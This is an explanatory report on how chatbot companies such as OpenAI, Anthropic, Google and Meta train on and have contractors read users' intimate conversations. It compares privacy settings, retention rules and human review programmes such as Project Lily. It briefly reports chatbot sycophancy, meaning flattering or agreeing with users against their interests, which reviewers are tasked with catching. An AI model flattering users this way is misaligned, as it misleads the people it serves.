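# Training AI chatbots on intimate user conversations, and the problem of consent

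## What does it mean to train a chatbot on intimate conversations?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, computer programs that write text by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another. What a model predicts depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, and training on chats means adjusting them using people's conversations with the chatbot or ratings of those conversations. Most large providers do this with consumer chats unless the user opts out. Some of the chats contain intimate disclosures, meaning things about health, state of mind, sexuality, relationships or secrets that a person would normally tell very few people. One student in the study *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described sharing fears with ChatGPT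 that would be hard to share even with a close friend.

### The path of one conversation

In a hypothetical example, a woman tells a chatbot that she drank on Friday after fourteen months sober. She says she was with a colleague she has been sleeping with since the spring, and that her husband doesn't know about the drinking or the affair. She asks whether to tell him before or after she talks to her Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor. The chatbot suggests calling the sponsor first and drafts a text message for her. She presses the thumbs-up button under the answer.

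By then the company has stored the conversation, since it appears in her chat history. Whether it can be used for training depends on her settings and, less obviously, on that thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, but if they rate a response, the entire conversation can be used even after they opt out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* also allows the entire related conversation to be used. Anthropic keeps a rated chat for up to five years and removes its link to the user's ID before using it. The woman meant to rate only a draft text message, but her rating also covers what she wrote about the affair.

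A provider with hundreds of millions of users has more chats than it can usefully process, so it next has to choose a sample, perhaps at random, by topic or by poor ratings. OpenAI's help pages on training give no figure for how many chats the company picks and no criteria for picking them. They do describe filtering steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that OpenAI removes duplicate content to lower the risk that a model repeats its training data. In the woman's chat, a filter might delete her name, her husband's name and the town. It would probably leave the relapse and the affair, because they are what she is asking about. An employee or contractor may then read and rate the chat, and whatever remains can enter training at several points.

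### Where a chat can enter

Developers begin with pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text by predicting each next word. The penalty for each word is −log p(word | all the words before it), which is small if the model gave the correct word a high probability, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. If a developer continued this process on raw chat logs, the model would be trained to produce the woman's own sentences, such as "I drank on Friday", word by word. No other stage copies a user's words into training so directly. OpenAI lists users among its sources of information and states that different types of information may be used at different stages, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT conversations are used in pre-training.

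Next comes post-training, in which the model learns how to respond. One form of it uses supervised examples, each pairing a conversation with a good answer. The answer may be one the chatbot gave and the user liked, or one that an expert wrote afterwards. Developers commonly calculate the penalty on the answer alone. The user's words are still in the training record and affect how the parameters change, but the model is not trained to produce them. However, if the answer repeats a detail from the conversation ("since your husband doesn't know about the affair"), the model learns to write that detail too.

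In a preference comparison, a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same conversation. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The standard training penalty is −log σ(r(c, a) − r(c, b)), where c is the conversation, a is the answer that won, b is the answer that lost, r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The woman's words are part of c, and the formula produces a single number.

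Reinforcement learning then uses that number. The chatbot's model receives a conversation as a prompt and writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes the method as trial and error, with rewards for responses that people prefer.

Developers can also use conversations in two ways that don't change the chatbot's own parameters. One is to build an evaluation set, a fixed collection of test conversations used to score versions of a model and decide which to release. The other is to train a safety classifier directly on users' words. This separate model gives messages labels such as "possible suicidal intent" but does not write replies.

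Less of this training than one might think uses only a judgement about the answer. A reward model cannot learn from a thumbs-up alone, because it must also be given the prompt and the answer. Once trained, it can score answers to prompts that no user wrote. A chatbot trained on those scores learns something from the woman's approval without being trained on any of her sentences.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a rare public account of this work on intimate material. The company used data from real conversations, among other tools, to find out where its model handled psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance badly. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour and post-trained the model to follow them. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and some by rating the model's. They agreed with each other 71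 to 77% of the time, so the "right" answer is not always clear. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards dropped by 65 to 80%. It does not say whether the clinicians were answering real users' messages. Still, the case is a reminder that people in distress can benefit from this kind of training as well as be harmed by it.

Training is different from other things that can happen to a chat. A memory feature saves notes about a user and adds them to that user's later chats without changing the model's parameters. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of 7,051 memory entries without the user asking. Companies may also use chats to choose which ads a user sees. *Advertising to the distressed*, by Gross and van Kolfschooten, reports that ChatGPT has been trialling advertising since February 2026. Courts can order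 a company to keep chats or hand them over. Share links put a copy of a chat on the open web. Chats can also leak, and the Congressional Research Service reports that over 300,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok did so in 2025. The controls are separate too. According to OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ*, turning off training does not delete any chats, and ads have their own settings.

### How often people confide in chatbots

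The best-known figures concern crises. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.01%. TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day* gives a total of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% of whom would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI cautions that the groups overlap, that its detection system raises false alarms and that the estimates may change materially.

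Health questions are far more common. A quarter of those 800 million users asked at least one in a given week, and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) put health care at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the weekly number had passed 300 million people by July 2026, but doesn't give the total number of users for comparison. Many of these questions are about insurance plans and bills, so the figures are a rough upper bound on intimate health conversations.

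How common emotional use appears depends on whether one counts messages or people. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports, from OpenAI's 2025 usage study, that relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, by a co-author of that study, uses the 1.9% figure to rebut a popular claim, based on posts in online forums, that therapy and companionship are the top use of generative AI. A 2026 report cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 1 in 10 adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 1 in 25 for companionship. Both sets of figures can be true, because someone who asks forty questions about spreadsheets and one about a failing marriage would be included in the survey's 1 in 10 on the strength of a single message.

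A deeper problem with the 1.9% figure is that it comes from sorting messages by topic, and a person can disclose a great deal under a dull topic. Researchers who look for disclosures in the logs themselves find many more. The early reference point, *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), analysed English conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free chatbot access in return for sharing their chats. Newer studies ask users to donate their full ChatGPT histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gathered them from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, as did Zaman and Hoque.

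| Study | What the researchers counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Names and other details that detection software flags | over 70% | sampled WildChat queries |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Sensitive topics beyond such details, such as sexual preferences or drug use | almost 15% | sampled WildChat queries |
| Karnam and colleagues | Any personal data about the user or others | 35% | conversations of 300 users |
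| Karnam and colleagues | Mental health as the topic | 5.7% | conversations of 300 users |
| Zaman and Garimella | Any personal information | 34.5% | 1.24 million user messages |
| Zaman and Hoque | Personal health information | 21.3% | 179,057 conversations |
| Zaman and Hoque | A stigmatized condition (mental or reproductive health, sexually transmitted infection, substance use) | 8.1% | the 38,165 conversations with health information |

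The high figures somewhat overstate how much intimate information people share. The 70% includes names of characters in stories. In Zaman and Hoque's data, the largest group of "health disclosures" consists of people who mention their age, sex or job to frame a health question. Stigmatized conditions account for about 1.7% of all conversations, which is probably an undercount because the classifier gave each conversation only one category.

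The samples are also skewed in different directions. WildChat may have attracted people who wanted to write erotica away from their own accounts, as Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge. Donors were paid volunteers, and a person with a serious secret has good reason not to volunteer. Karnam and colleagues included only people with at least 100 conversations. The three studies from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan share one pool of donors, so their agreement is weak evidence. A reasonable guess is that around a third of conversations contain something personal and a few percent contain something the user would badly want to keep private.

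The evidence that people are using chatbots more intimately is clearer than the evidence on how common such use is. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 users. The share of conversations in which these users mainly expressed feelings, views or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points, to roughly a fifth of conversations in each country by the end. Because the comparison follows the same people, an influx of more expressive new users cannot explain the rise.

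### Why companies want these chats, and why the intimate ones are hard to leave out

OpenAI says that exposure to real-world problems makes its models more accurate, and that chats help it understand what users need and prefer. This is plausible. A hired writer asked for a test question about relapse would probably write a tidy one, but a chatbot has to handle messages like that of the woman in the example, who combined a relapse, an affair and a request for a text message. Chats also contain feedback that web pages lack, because users rephrase, complain, give up or come back the next day to report how things went.

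Another common explanation is that developers have already used much of the public web and are short of new text, and that private chats supply new text competitors cannot collect. OpenAI does not give this reason in its help pages. The closest it comes is saying that it generates synthetic data (training material written by models) partly to fill in areas where data is sparse or imbalanced.

Intimate chats are hard to exclude from training without losing its benefits, mainly because people share private details in the same conversations as ordinary requests. A researcher who worked on *How People Use ChatGPT* read 400 expressive conversations in full and found that purely emotional ones were rare and nearly all contained a request. A user in Brazil asked for an explanation of a verse of scripture, then described how a health condition was making a religious role hard to fulfil. Mireshghallah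 and colleagues found identifying details in 48% of translation requests, where few people would expect them. When OpenAI tested a dedicated space for health, more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside it. The company now excludes connected medical records, and conversations that use them, from training for its foundation models. But if a user types the same lab result into an ordinary chat without connecting any records, their ordinary training setting applies.

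Automatic detection can help keep intimate messages out of training data, but it misses some and also removes useful examples. Suppose that 500 of every million messages contain signs of suicidal intent, in line with OpenAI's 0.05%, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 450 messages correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, and it would miss 50. A company that only wants to exclude such messages can easily do without the 10,000, as it has plenty of other text. But the 50 missed messages would stay in the training data, which is a privacy problem, and excluding the 450 would remove examples of the moments when a bad answer can do the most harm. A broader exclusion would remove much more text. Dropping every chat with personal health information would have removed about one in five conversations from Zaman and Hoque's sample.

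## What do the large chatbot companies say they do with these chats?

Most large providers train on users' chats unless the user opts out. Their terms differ in ways that matter to someone who has confided in a chatbot, such as whether opting out covers earlier chats and whether deleting a chat keeps it out of future models.

### What the privacy policies allowed in 2025

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To find the documents a user would see, the Stanford researchers started from each company's main policy, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot. They collected 28 documents as they stood in May 2025, including six for OpenAI, and coded them by hand, mainly against the California Consumer Privacy Act. That law requires companies to disclose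 what personal information they collect and why, and it counts information about health, sex life and sexual orientation as sensitive.

The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. They counted Anthropic among them because of a change it announced in August 2025. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies don't mention AI training. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may use interactions to develop its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as not specified.

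Most of the companies say only that they "may" train on chats, and King and colleagues count a company as doing so unless it explicitly rules this out. That is a sensible reading for a user deciding what to type, but it cannot show how many chats a company uses or how often.

The study is inconsistent about whether Google offers a clear way to opt out. Its text groups Google with Meta as companies that don't, but its table lists Google as offering one. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) helps explain the confusion. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek using policies, help pages and settings screens from February 2026. Gemini users can keep future chats out of training by turning off a setting called "Keep Activity", but the same setting controls whether Google saves their chats beyond a short period.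 Someone who has talked to Gemini about a divorce for three months would have to choose between being able to return to those conversations and keeping new ones out of training. So Google does have an opt-out, but its name doesn't suggest any connection to training, and people who use it lose their chat history, while ChatGPT users who opt out keep theirs.

King and colleagues found no clear way for Meta's users to opt out. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* offers people in the European Union a form for objecting to training, but does not make clear whether the form covers the questions they ask Meta AI. The summary refers only to people's "public data", such as posts and comments, but the main text seems to let people object to all the uses Meta describes there, including training on those questions.

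### The terms side by side

Companies often revise these terms. OpenAI's help pages, including *Data controls in ChatGPT*, are dated as late as December 2026, but the details for Microsoft and Amazon are from May 2025 and may have changed since.

| Chatbot, source and date | Training by default | How to opt out | Retention | Sensitive content | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT: OpenAI, August to December 2026 | On | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use the privacy portal | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days | Steps to reduce personal information in training data; a warning not to enter sensitive information | Rated conversations; chats from before the opt-out; some security work |
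| Anthropic's Claude: Anthropic, 2026 | On, unless the user turns it off when asked | Turn off the model improvement setting | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Automated tools filter or obscure sensitive data | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety |
| Google's Gemini: Christakis, February 2026; default retention from King and colleagues, May 2025 | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years for chats that staff review | A warning not to enter confidential information | Chats on which the user gives feedback |
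| Meta AI: King and colleagues, May 2025; EU details from Meta, March 2026 | On | No clear route; an objection form in the EU | No fixed limit | No stated exclusion | Private messages stay out unless someone shares them with Meta's AI |
| Microsoft's Copilot: King and colleagues, May 2025 | On | An opt-out is available | Not indefinite, according to the study's table | Removal of names, contact details and "sensitive personal data" | No training on the contents of uploaded files or on signed-in users under 18 |
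| Amazon's Nova: King and colleagues, May 2025 | On, judging by a notice in the chatbot | None specified | Indefinite | No stated exclusion | None specified |
| xAI's Grok: Christakis, February 2026 | On | Separate settings on X and on grok.com | Up to 30 days for deleted and private chats | Not in Christakis's training table | Rated conversations |
| DeepSeek: Christakis, February 2026 | Allowed by the policy; default unclear | A right to opt out, but no clear route | Not in Christakis's training table | Not in Christakis's training table | Not in Christakis's training table |

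Christakis concludes that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default. This slightly overstates the evidence, because Christakis could not establish DeepSeek's default from its public documents. The Stanford study's claim is also slightly stronger than its evidence about Amazon.

People can use Grok through the social network X or at grok.com, and each has its own training setting. In January 2026, X revised its terms of service so that a user's "content" includes prompts and the chatbot's answers, which X may use "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this undercuts the opt-out. Another possible reading is that the terms give X broad permission and the setting records a promise not to use part of it. Under either reading, a user would have to compare two documents to notice the possible conflict.

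Four of the five chatbots in Christakis's comparison also have a temporary or private mode that keeps a single conversation out of training. (DeepSeek's entry lists none.) This is the simplest protection for someone who wants to discuss one painful subject without changing the general setting. However, OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and if the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat that follows the account's training setting.

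### What an opt-out leaves available for training

The best-known exception to an opt-out is for ratings. If a user who has opted out gives a thumbs-up, as in the example of the relapse, or a thumbs-down, OpenAI can train on the whole conversation. The opt-out still covers the user's other conversations. Christakis found the same rule at xAI. Google promises not to train on the chats of people who turn off "Keep Activity", but only if they don't submit feedback.

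Part of this rule is reasonable, because training a reward model requires more than the rating, and the rated answer may make sense only with the earlier messages. But the company doesn't need anything the user writes afterwards to understand the rating, and it could ask for permission when the user presses the button. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis objects that at least two providers let a click override the opt-out without warning the user. xAI explains the rule on a help page but not on the opt-out screen. OpenAI also explains it on its help site, but a second OpenAI page with the same title, updated in March 2026, describes how to opt out of training without mentioning the exception.

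Even someone who seldom rates answers can release a lot of text this way. If a person who has opted out rates one answer in a hundred, at random, the chance that a conversation with n answers includes at least one rating is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten answers and 39% for fifty. Long conversations are therefore much more likely to be released than short ones, and they give people more room to confide.

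A second limit is that when a user opts out, OpenAI promises only to keep new conversations out of training. If someone wrote to ChatGPT about an eating disorder from January to May and opted out in June, the promise would not cover those five months of chats. Anthropic goes further in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, which states that when a Claude user turns training off, the company also stops using that person's stored chats in future training runs. It does not remove them from runs that have already started or from finished models.

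Some of ChatGPT's other controls offer less protection than they seem to. Where the feature is available, users can lock a chat, such as one about an affair, to hide it from the usual sidebar, search and notifications. But locked and archived chats still follow the account's training setting. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also turn training off, but the choice is saved only in that browser. Voice mode has a separate control for sharing data for training.

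Companies also make exceptions for safety and security. OpenAI may use content from Daybreak, a program for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has turned training off. That will affect few people who confide in ChatGPT, but Anthropic's exception is more relevant to intimate chats. If its automated systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train models for its safeguards team, whatever the user's setting. Conversations about self-harm or sex are probably more likely than most to be flagged, so intimate chats may well be overrepresented among flagged conversations.

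### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to have the strictest rule of the large US developers. Under its *Privacy Policy* at the time, it did not train on chats unless users explicitly opted in, except for material that users reported to it, for example by giving feedback, and conversations flagged for safety review.

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced new terms for its free plan and its two paid plans for individuals, Pro and Max, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). New users would choose whether to allow training on their chats while signing up. Existing users saw a pop-up window about the new terms. According to the news article *Anthropic users face a new choice*, the window had a prominent black "Accept" button and, below it, a much smaller switch for training that was already set to on. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch agreed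 to training.

Users could put off the decision until the new policy took effect. It was due on 28 September, but Anthropic's log of policy changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, shows that the company later moved the date to 8 October. After that, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude, and they could select "off" without losing access.

The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. Anthropic includes "the entire related conversation" in the data it may train on, so if a user with training turned on added a question to a chat from 2024, Anthropic could apparently train on the earlier messages too, even though the user wrote them while the opt-in rule still applied.

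The switch also affects how long Anthropic may keep chats. The limit is five years with training on, and remains 30 days with it off. A user who only wanted to help improve the model therefore also accepted much longer storage, although deleting a chat overrides the five-year period. Anthropic said the longer period would support model development and safety improvements. Christakis recommends separating the two decisions, so that agreeing to training does not change how long a company keeps a chat.

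Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice, and told them they were always in control of the setting. Its critics described it as a move to opt-out. Wheeler (2025) used that term in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Thurrott's *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Chat Transcripts* reported that Anthropic would train on user data "by default". King and colleagues also classify the new rule as opt-out, although one of their footnotes describes the change backwards. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) called it a hybrid.

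Both descriptions are partly right, but "opt-out" is more accurate. A Claude user who accepted the terms and left the switch alone contributed every new chat. Under a true opt-in, that user would have contributed nothing. Anthropic did require every user to respond to the prompt, and Christakis calls the result one of the more visible opt-outs in the comparison. A ChatGPT user may never open the settings menu that contains the equivalent switch. When Anthropic updated its policy again in July 2026, it wrote that its commitments had not changed and listed users' control over training among them. That commitment is weaker than the one it dropped in 2025, which required a user's explicit permission.

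### How long chats are kept, and what deleting them does

Developers keep producing new models, so the longer a company keeps a chat, the more models it could train on it. A chat kept for five years could go into several generations of models, while one erased within a month can be used only in training that happens during that month.

Anthropic's 30-day figure applies to chats that the user deletes. According to the company's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat leaves the user's history at once and Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days. Other chats stay in the history after a month, under either setting. The five-year figure applies to de-identified copies in the training pipeline. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation as breaking its usage rules, the company keeps the conversation for up to two years and the scores those systems assign for up to seven years.

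As of May 2025, Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default and let users change this to three or 36 months. Meta sets no comparable limit. It keeps information for as long as it needs it to provide its products, comply with the law or protect its own or others' interests, which could mean almost any period. King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI in a table as keeping chats indefinitely, but they write in the text that all six companies appear to keep some chats that long, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Most likely, the table describes ordinary chats and the text includes special cases.

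Deleting a chat has different effects at different companies. Anthropic promises not to use deleted chats in future training. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, except those it keeps for legal or security reasons or has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. A de-identified copy in a training dataset could therefore outlast the original. Google can keep a chat that a human reviewer has read for up to three years after the user deletes it. At all three companies, deleting a chat doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it, so a user who regrets a disclosure is better off deleting it soon, before the company copies it into a training dataset.

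### What the companies promise about sensitive content

None of the eight companies promises to exclude ordinary chats from training if they are intimate. Most of their commitments concern details that identify a person. In 2025 King and colleagues found that only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data from chats before training. Its list covers names, phone numbers, addresses, email addresses and account identifiers, and the company also tries to blur faces in uploaded images. The list also includes "sensitive personal data", but as an example of information that may identify someone, so it is unclear whether Microsoft would delete a user's description of a miscarriage if the text contained no name.

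Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". A user can't tell from this, or from OpenAI's account of its own filtering, whether a particular paragraph about sex or depression will stay in the training data. In May 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta did not commit to removing or de-identifying personal data in chats before training. They may do so in practice, since companies sometimes describe such work in technical reports, where few users would look.

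A filter that removes every name still leaves the context, and King and colleagues point out that the context can reveal more than the bare fact. A form might record only that a person is HIV-positive, but in a chat the person may explain that they contracted HIV by injecting drugs.

OpenAI and Google deal with the problem partly by telling users to be careful. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want "reviewed or used", and Google gives a similar warning inside Gemini. The warnings are honest, since staff and contractors may read some chats, but people can't easily follow them when they need help with something sensitive, such as panic attacks.

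Meta's position in the EU raises a different problem, because the person who discloses something may not be the one who decides whether Meta can train on it. Meta says that it does not train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with its AI. It added that exception in March 2026. If a woman tells her sister about a pregnancy on WhatsApp, and the sister pastes the message into Meta AI to ask how to reply, Meta may train on it, and the woman who wrote it may never find out.

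### Business accounts get the opposite default

The same companies usually don't train on organizations' chats by default. OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or ChatGPT for Healthcare, or on what developers send through its API (the interface for building its models into other software), unless the organization opts in. Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its API and its products for companies, government and education. King and colleagues found the same pattern across their sample, which they call a two-tiered system because businesses are protected by default while consumers have to ask for the same protection.

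They write that paying customers have this privacy by default, but it depends on whether the account falls under a company's business terms. People who pay for ChatGPT Plus or Pro, or for Claude Pro or Max, still get the consumer default. When a nurse describes a patient's symptoms in a hospital's ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace, the chat is not used for training by default, but it would be if the patient typed the same symptoms into a personal account.

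Business customers can also get stricter limits on data retention, while consumers have no comparable way to negotiate. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, with exceptions such as legal duties and enforcement of its usage rules. Under agreements with some customers, it keeps no data. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported in November that enterprise customers using Mythos and Fable can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

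The business default shows that providers can run a chatbot for millions of people without training on what they write. But providers may still depend on consumer chats for training because they exclude business chats by default. A work account is also not a safe place for secrets. OpenAI notes that an organization's own retention and access policies apply to its workspace. An employee who writes about a drinking problem there is better protected from training than in a personal account, but the employer may be able to read it.

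## Do people read the conversations?

People read some of the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed that people review chats to improve their models, Google tells Gemini users the same, and contractors for Meta have described the work to reporters. Reviewers can read only a small share of all chats, but users usually cannot know which ones.

### Project Lily

The most detailed account is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which is based on leaked internal documents and real users' prompts. The technology news site 404 Media published it on 14 September 2026. It reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors, under the codename Project Lily, to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors can see whole conversations as well as single questions.

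According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarizes the 404 Media report, reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the question. They also look for condescension, emojis, "AI-speak" and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests). Under the guidelines, ChatGPT must not pretend to be human, so it may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". Reviewers flag obvious factual errors but don't otherwise grade accuracy, and separate teams look for threats of harm or self-harm. The job pays more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and said the rules keep changing and often clash.

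Suppose ChatGPT had told the woman who relapsed, "I know what that's like, and you're so brave for sharing it", followed by a heart emoji. A reviewer would mark the reply down for claiming an experience ChatGPT never had, and probably for the flattery and the emoji too. The reply also fails to answer her question about whom to tell first, but the reviewer would have to read about the relapse and the affair to notice that.

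Reviewers don't see usernames. OpenAI first runs the text through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has previously used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live.

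That summary could reveal more than the conversation does. If someone asks ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter, the summary might mention an eating disorder they discussed in a different chat. The user may not know that ChatGPT saved that detail. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had initiated most of them, and the entries often included psychological or personal data.

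OpenAI has a plausible reason to show reviewers the summary. ChatGPT can use memories when it writes a reply, so a reviewer who sees an unexpected remark about gluten needs to know whether it came from a saved note. But OpenAI could meet that need by showing only the notes that affected the reply.

For a rough estimate, suppose that 300 contractors each read 1,000 conversations a week, the low end of the "thousands" that one Meta contractor described in 2025. Together they would read 15.6 million a year. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so even if every conversation came from a different person, fewer than 2% of users would have a chat read in a year. The true figure could be much lower if reviewers work slowly. The chance would be higher for heavy users and for people whose chats fit whatever criteria OpenAI uses to pick them.

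### What OpenAI told its users

Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether ChatGPT users know that people are reading their chats, and the person said no. 404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users this. According to Constantin, the company didn't answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the article came out.

As of December 2026, OpenAI lists four reasons why authorized staff and service providers may look at a user's content: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to provide support or fix problems, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve model performance. OpenAI says that it logs all access and that staff must complete privacy training first. Tech Times UK described very similar wording two days after the 404 Media report, so the notice was in place by then, but it is unclear what users could read before the report.

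OpenAI therefore discloses human review to people who look for it, but the wording suggests something smaller than Project Lily. It refers to "a limited number" of people, and to sending "select portions of content" to service providers for "data annotation". Many readers won't realize that data annotation can mean a contractor reading their chat. Google's notice that humans review some saved chats is easier to find, because it appears in Gemini itself.

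A ChatGPT user who wants to avoid this kind of review can turn training off or use a temporary chat. Staff may still read chats for the other three reasons. Presumably, a reviewer could also read a conversation if the user gives a response a thumbs-up, even after opting out.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI the same month. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Law360 does not report a ruling on these allegations. The suit would cover other users only if a court certifies a class.

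"Millions" is plausible, given the rough calculation above. The claim that OpenAI misled people is harder to judge. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations and described users' data as "among the most sensitive information in your digital life". Someone who read that could reasonably assume that outside contractors weren't reading chats either. In OpenAI's defence, a company can treat data as sensitive and still let people read it under strict controls, as hospitals do with medical records, though patients generally expect staff to read those. Constantin also argues that European law required OpenAI to inform users when it collected their chats, whether or not a contractor could identify them.

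### Meta's contractors saw names and selfies

A year earlier, contractors for Meta had described seeing more identifying information. Four of them spoke to Business Insider, and Smith's *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (2025) and Shibu's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (2025) summarize its report. Meta had hired them through Outlier and Alignerr, which supply people to train AI. They said users flirted with Meta's chatbot, talked about problems in their lives and treated it like a friend or romantic partner. Some users sent selfies and explicit photos. One worker saw personal information in more than half of the thousands of chats they reviewed each week.

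Some users had typed in their own names, phone numbers or email addresses, which Meta's privacy policy warns against. The contractors said Meta also placed personal data alongside the chat histories. A user who had left out their name could therefore still have been identifiable to the person reading their chats.

Four workers are too small a sample to show how common such details were across all of Meta's projects. But two of them had also worked for other technology companies, and both said personal information was more common in Meta's tasks.

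Meta's reply partly supports their account. The company told Smith that contractors on projects to personalize its AI may access "certain personal information" in line with its privacy policies and AI terms. It also said that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see, instructs them how to handle any personal information they come across, and prohibits unauthorized sharing or misuse.

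OpenAI's reviewers appear to see less identifying information than Meta's did. But both companies have given reviewers background information about users along with their chats, probably because the chatbots personalize their replies. As chatbots remember more about people, reviewers who check personalized replies may see more too.

Cox reports that Anthropic also confirmed using human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, Anthropic limits this to users who switch the relevant setting on, and removes account identifiers first. However, the training switch in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up was already on when existing users saw it.

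Companies used human reviewers before chatbots became popular. Smith recalls reports from 2019 that Apple contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive Siri recordings, and that Amazon had thousands of people reviewing Alexa clips. Microsoft's contractors heard children's voices after Xbox consoles started listening by accident. Chatbot users, by contrast, disclose things deliberately, and often write much more than people say to a voice assistant.

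### Why companies pay people to read chats

Developers need someone to judge whether a reply is condescending, because no answer key can settle it, and training a reward model takes many such judgements. Users' ratings are cheaper, but users rate few answers and may reward flattery. Reviewers with written guidelines have less reason to reward it, and they can also notice new problems that nobody has built a test for yet.

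Tech Times UK describes Project Lily as evaluation, while Cox describes contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Both could be right, because a company can use the same ratings to compare two versions of a model and to train a reward model.

Software could do much of this work. A few lines of code can count emojis. A language model given the guidelines can check whether a reply ignores the question or claims human experiences, and it can apply a new rule to every chat at once. It is less useful when two rules conflict, because someone at the company has to decide which takes priority. An automated rater may also share the chatbot's faults. If both models mistake flattery for politeness, the rater will give flattering replies high scores.

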